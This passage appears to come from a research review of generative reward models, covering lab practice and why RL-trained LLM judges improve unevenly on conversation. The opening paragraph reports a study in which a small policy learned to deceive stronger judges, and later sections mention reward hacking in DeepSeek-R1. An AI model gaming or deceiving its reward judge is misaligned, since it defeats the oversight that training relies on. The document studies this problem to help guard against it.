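The study shows that a small policy can learn to deceive much stronger judges, and that neither a high benchmark score nor a second model's approval is enough to rule this out. It does not establish that people would prefer policies trained by reasoning judges, or that the outputs that deceived gpt-oss-120b would also deceive people. The researchers recognised those outputs as deceptive when they read them. They recommend training judges on adversarial examples, updating the judges' instructions and rubrics during training, and combining several judges.

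### Generative reward models in laboratories' own training

Developers of large models have made generative judges part of their standard training. DeepSeek did so before DeepSeek-R1. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 used voting to judge answers to open-ended questions for its own training. Six votes raised its RewardBench average from 87.0% to 89.6%. The largest gain was on Reasoning, from 84.3% to 89.2%, and the Chat score did not change.

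In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model trained with both rewards for checkable tasks and what *Kimi K2* (2025) calls a self-critique rubric reward. The Kimi website gives writing a research report as an example of a task without a checkable answer. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) describes the procedure. Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on preference data so that it could judge competently. One instance of Kimi K2 then wrote several responses to a prompt, and another compared them in pairs against rubrics, including a core rubric for the main behaviours Moonshot wanted, such as clarity and relevance.

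A reader's summary of *Kimi K2* adds that Moonshot kept updating the judge during reinforcement learning, using tasks with checkable answers. This assumes that practice at recognising correct solutions will also improve the judge's assessments of writing. In Mix-GRM's training, a similar reward improved the baseline judge much more on correctness than on preference.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports rule-based rewards for reasoning and for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools. For general tasks, a generative reward model applies a separate rubric to each prompt. DeepSeek trained the model on all these tasks in one stage of GRPO, within a run of thousands of steps. It had used learned rewards for only 400 steps in DeepSeek-R1 because of reward hacking, so the longer run suggests that DeepSeek now considers its reward model harder to exploit. To improve the proofs of an experimental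 variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the company also adopted the data and reward method of DeepSeekMath-V2.

*DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) drops scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train it to answer and judge together. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest reasoning judge in the Meta and Yale study. DeepSeek states that the model's reasoning carries over into its judging, that this makes the scores highly robust, and that only a small, varied set of human annotations is needed, but the passage gives no measurements to support these claims. Measuring what reasoning adds would require training the same policy twice, once with a judge that reasons and once with a judge that does not, and having people compare the results.

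Training the judge alongside the policy addresses the problem that Pan and colleagues describe, because the judge can keep learning from the kinds of answers the policy currently writes. Yu and colleagues instead finish training their judge before using it to train a policy. But joint training corrects a weakness only if some label exposes it. When the policy and judge are the same network, the judge is likely to give a high score to a bad answer that the policy wrongly treats as good, and finding the mistake takes a different model or a person.

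## Explanations for the uneven transfer to judging

Rewarding correct answers taught models to write very long reasoning about mathematics, but rewarding correct verdicts mostly left judgements short. Judges also improved more on mathematics and code than on conversation. Four causes could contribute, possibly together: rewards for lucky guesses, wrong preference labels, preferences that depend on which principles matter, and starting models trained on few careful judgements. Some of these explain the short judgements better than they explain the difference between subjects.

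### Rewards for lucky verdicts

A random guess is right half the time when a model chooses between two answers, but only once in a thousand attempts on an AIME problem, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* points out that developers often remove multiple-choice questions from mathematical training data because they are easy to guess, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Developers cannot rewrite a pairwise comparison this way.

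Suppose a model reasons soundly in a share *s* of its attempts and is then always right, and otherwise guesses among *k* possible answers. The share of rewarded attempts that rest on a guess is

$$\frac{(1-s)/k}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

With *s* at one half, this is 0.1% for the AIME and 33% for pairwise verdicts. GRPO reinforces the text of all these attempts.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how an unreliable reward affects GRPO. Let *J* be the probability that a good output earns the reward minus the probability that a bad one does, and let σ be the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of good outputs then exceeds that of bad ones by *J*/σ. If "good" means soundly reasoned, this gap in the invented model above is about 2.0 on the AIME but only 0.5/0.43 ≈ 1.15 on pairs. In the paper's analysis, learning reaches the same final accuracy whenever *J* is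 positive, and a lower *J* only slows it down, so longer training should make up for guessing.

Guessing can explain why judging improves less with training than problem-solving does. It doesn't explain why judging conversation improves less than judging mathematics, because a judge comparing two mathematical solutions also has only two verdicts to choose from. In Zhang and colleagues' Mix-GRM experiments, the baseline judge gained 4.2 points on correctness and 0.7 on preference from the same reward. Guessing could produce that difference only if shortcuts work better on conversation, for example because people often prefer the longer or tidier answer.

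### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Several groups have measured how often a correct verdict comes with a poor justification. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared judges' critiques with human ones on HelpSteer3. The critiques were flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. On MATH-500, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

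*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for a correct verdict reached for the wrong reason. In its example, a user froze during a presentation. One answer comforts the user, and the other explains the physiology of anxiety and recommends more practice. The judge correctly prefers the comforting answer, but does so because that answer uses bullet points. The researchers trained one 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a reward for correct verdicts, and another with a reward that also required its reasons to match a reference judgement.

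| Test and training | Correct verdicts | Wrong reasons among these | Verdict and reasons both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, none | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| HelpSteer3, verdict reward | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 |
| HelpSteer3, verdict and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 |
| PPE Preference, none | 65.2 | 36.9 | 41.1 |
| PPE Preference, verdict reward | 65.7 | 45.7 | 35.6 |
| PPE Preference, verdict and reasons | 65.7 | 26.9 | 48.1 |

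Training on verdicts alone made the larger judge slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, the same training changed the share of wrong reasons by only one or two percentage points on these tests. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference judgements and did the grading, so some reasons marked wrong may be sound but absent from its reference judgements. Gemini's own share of wrong reasons was the lowest of any model, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3.

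Wang and colleagues found a similar decline using reasons written by people. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of human reasons that a judge recovered from 25% to 21% on HelpSteer3, and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. A judge trained on both verdicts and reasons earned almost the same verdict reward, so giving superficial reasons had little effect on the first judge's reward.

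Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, show why rewarding only the verdict cannot prevent this. The expected reward is the probability of a correct verdict, so two judges with the same accuracy earn the same expected reward however they justify their choices. Their method, DeCert, checks whether a judgement's claims are true, whether it covers the important differences, and whether its assessments support the verdict. It then trains the judge to prefer the better justified of two correct judgements. The table shows DeCert's gain on RM-Bench, in percentage points, over the same model trained on the same data using only verdicts.

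| Starting model | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | +1.1 | +3.9 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.0 | +1.9 | +1.0 | +6.6 |

Both judges improved more on chat than on mathematics. This would be expected if shortcuts had mainly impaired their judgement of conversation, but the training pairs were mostly open-ended, which may also have led to larger gains on chat.

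Rewarding a judge for good reasons does not remove the accuracy gap between subjects. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's RM-Bench accuracy by about three points on both chat and mathematics, so chat was still 20 points lower. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the gap narrowed from 27 points to 21. On PPE Preference, Lai and colleagues' judge gave much better reasons but did not predict any more of the human votes.

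A direct test of the guessing explanation would change only the odds that a guess is correct. A judge could train on the same questions but pick the best of eight answers instead of the better of two. In the example above, this would cut the share of rewarded verdicts that are guesses from 33% to 11%. If guessing holds back the judging of conversation in particular, accuracy should rise more on conversation than on mathematics.

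### Wrong labels

Suppose a judge picks the truly better answer with probability *a*, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, independently of the judge's own mistakes. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

The measured improvement in accuracy is therefore the true improvement multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. With a quarter of the labels wrong (*e* = 0.25), raising true accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 raises measured accuracy only from 0.60 to 0.70, and a perfect judge scores 0.75. In training, the extra reward for better judgement is reduced by the same factor.

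Annotators' disagreements give a rough estimate of *e*. Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 creative-writing comparisons and discarded those on which they disagreed, which left 207, or 59%. If each annotator errs independently with probability *e*, all three agree on a share 1 − 3*e*(1 − *e*) of the pairs. Setting this share to 59% gives an *e* of about 0.16. Any two annotators would then agree on 73% of the pairs, close to the rate at which people confirmed RMB's labels. The estimate is too high if the researchers also discarded pairs on which the annotators chose the same answer for different reasons.

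Errors in the test labels alone cannot explain the unequal gains. Suppose the baseline judge in the Mix-GRM experiments improved as much on preference as on correctness, and only wrong preference labels in the test hid the improvement. Then 1 − 2*e* would have to equal 0.7/4.2, or one sixth, so *e* would be about 0.42. With that many wrong labels, even a perfect judge would score only 58%, but this judge scored 68.9%. Either wrong labels impaired the training itself, or something else was involved.

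During training, a wrong label reverses the reward of every judgement in a group. In a group with one success and three failures, the success's advantage changes from 1.73 to −1.73, and each failure's changes from −0.58 to 0.58. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that if such reversals happen with probability *e*, the expected advantages are 1 − 2*e* times the correct ones. At *e* = 0.25, the invented judge's gap between sound reasoning and guessing falls from 1.15 to 0.58, less than a third of the gap on the AIME.

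The training signal is still correct on average, and in their experiments that was usually enough for training to work. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and reversed the rewards of whole groups at random. The average reward on held-out problems fell by less than one point when they reversed up to 20% of groups and by two points at 30%, though both losses were smaller than the uncertainty. It fell sharply at 40% and above. But they chose the errors at random again each time a problem came up, so over repeated passes each problem usually got the correct reward more often than the wrong one, whereas a wrong preference label stays wrong on every pass.

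Lasting errors do more damage. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a mathematical dataset that earlier work had treated as entirely wrong and removed 16% of its items, mostly because their answers were correct. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mixtures of correct and wrong answers. Accuracy fell steadily, by 1.5% with a tenth of the answers wrong and by 9.8% with all of them wrong. The traces also became shorter, with the average on AIME problems falling from 1,343 tokens with clean data to 932 with only wrong answers.

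This effect on length could help explain why judges' reasoning traces are so short. Yet J1's traces settled at around 500 tokens even though Whitehouse and colleagues constructed its training pairs so that the labels would usually be right.

Wrong labels may also be worse for judges than for models that solve problems. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish wrong labels that the model can produce from those it cannot. If a mathematics problem has an absurd label that no attempt matches, every attempt earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from it under GRPO. If the label is a mistake the model sometimes makes, GRPO reinforces the mistake. With a tenth of the labels wrong, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.5% on six mathematics benchmarks when it could not produce the wrong labels and 38.2% when it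 could. The difference almost disappeared with half the labels wrong, but with 90% wrong, the model averaged 36.2% when it could not produce them and 21.7% when it could, which was below the untrained model's 24.8%. A judge choosing between two answers can always produce the wrong verdict, so nearly all its wrong labels are the kind that GRPO can reinforce.

Researchers could test the effect of label noise by permanently reversing a quarter of the labels on mathematical pairs and having nine people label each conversational pair. If each annotator errs independently a quarter of the time, the majority label will be wrong 5% of the time. If noise is the main cause of the uneven transfer, the gain on mathematics should shrink and the gain on conversation should grow.

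### Deciding which principles matter

Some disagreements about a letter of condolence are not errors. One reader wants warmth and another wants brevity, and both may judge the two letters accurately. Sun and colleagues represent a judgement as a weighted sum of comparisons on separate criteria, which makes the difficulty easy to see. Suppose letter A is ahead by 0.6 on warmth and behind by 0.8 on brevity, with weight *w* on warmth and 1 − *w* on brevity. The overall comparison is

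$$0.6\,w - 0.8\,(1-w) = 1.4\,w - 0.8$$

and A wins only if *w* is above 0.57. Further reasoning can refine the 0.6 and the 0.8 by rereading the letters, but no amount of rereading reveals the reader's *w*. In DeCert, the developer sets the weights in advance.

On this account, judges should lag on conversation even when labels are clean and their reasons are good. Two results fit this. Accuracy on PPE Preference did not change in Lai and colleagues' experiment. In an ablation in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, rewarding a 7-billion-parameter judge for good critiques raised its accuracy by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 but by only 0.4 on LitBench, which tests preferences in creative writing. The account would also explain why a reference answer helped DeepSeek-GRM so much on checkable questions, where the principle is already settled and only the solution is missing.

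Other results fit this explanation less well. In the Meta and Yale study, one model supplied every label, and reasoning helped a judge predict that model's choices even though many of the requests were open-ended. The judge had first imitated the model's own reasoning, and may have learned from it how much weight to give each quality of a response. Reasoning can also help a judge notice clues to the right weights, such as whether a letter is for a close friend or a colleague.

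Researchers could test this explanation against the others by telling the judge which principles and weights lie behind each label. If choosing the principles is the obstacle, reasoning should then help much more with judging conversation. Xiong and colleagues' Multi-Crit comes close to this test because it gives the judge one criterion at a time. Reasoning helped the small judges there but hardly helped the larger ones, so knowing the principle was not enough to make long reasoning useful.

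### What the starting model has seen

Textbooks, forums and code repositories contain many worked solutions. Careful written comparisons of two letters, with reasons for each step, are much rarer. Since reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model already sometimes writes, rewarding the verdict may reinforce only short, shallow judgements.

The effect of example judgements partly supports this. RM-R1's warm-up helped mainly on Chat, though it mostly recovered performance that reinforcement learning had lost there. In the Meta and Yale study, judges that had imitated reasoning traces gave their policies rewards consistent with the reference judge's, while judges trained by GRPO alone did not. Both results could also come from copying a stronger teacher's judgements.

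*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) provides indirect evidence that writing reasoning and criticising it are different skills. Qwen3-8B answered factual questions, getting 23% right, and various judges decided whether each answer was correct. When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers, it accepted 58% if it saw only the answer and 88% if it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43% without the reasoning and 19% with it. A model that can write fluent reasoning may thus be easily misled by it, although Qwen3-8B also lacked many of the facts it needed to spot the errors.

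Wang and colleagues' results count against this explanation. Before any training as a judge, their model mostly gave reasons that cited specific evidence in the answers. Rewarding its verdicts led it to make vaguer remarks, such as that one answer is more detailed. Adding a reward for good reasons raised the share that cited evidence to 98.7%. Because the model already tended to cite evidence before this training, rewards for vague reasons explain the change better than a shortage of examples does.

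Researchers could test whether a shortage of example judgements explains the uneven transfer by training two copies of a base model on the same amount of extra text, using worked solutions for one and careful judgements for the other. They would then train both with GRPO on the same preference pairs. If both learned to judge conversation equally well, the shortage could not be the main obstacle. The example judgements should cover subjects that do not appear in the test, so that the model cannot do well by copying opinions from them.

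### Early models and easy benchmarks

Another explanation is that reasoning transfers well, but researchers tested early models on benchmarks that were too easy. RewardBench leaves strong general models little room for improvement. On harder tests, gains also appear outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* lists the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 at 70.0% on LitBench, 4.6 points above DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but does not reason at length. The lead on RewardBench 2 was 18.6 points, so the benefit was real but uneven. The two models also differed in their later training.

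Lai and colleagues tested four newer models, all from 2025, with and without reasoning. The table shows the models' results on the human votes in PPE Preference, where none scored near the maximum.

| Model | Correct verdicts, off | Correct verdicts, on | Wrong reasons, off | Wrong reasons, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 24.0 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 19.6 | 6.9 |
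| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (July 2025) | 60.4 | 61.5 | 44.8 | 33.7 |

Reasoning changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction, so weak models and easy questions cannot fully explain the uneven transfer. Reasoning improved the reasons that three of the four models gave for their verdicts, but this improvement would not show up in a benchmark that scores only the verdicts. The two columns compare separate versions of GPT-5 and of Qwen3-4B, so training may account for part of the change in those models.

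The quality of a judge's reasons may matter more when the judge supplies rewards for training. Lai and colleagues used a handful of judges to train policies. The policies' average scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the judges' verdict accuracy on PPE Preference, and 0.96 with the share of judgements in which both the verdict and the reasons were right. A handful of judges is too few to establish a general rule, and several came from the researchers' own method. But if the pattern holds, reasoning improves judging partly by improving the justifications, and tests that record only verdicts have underestimated the transfer.
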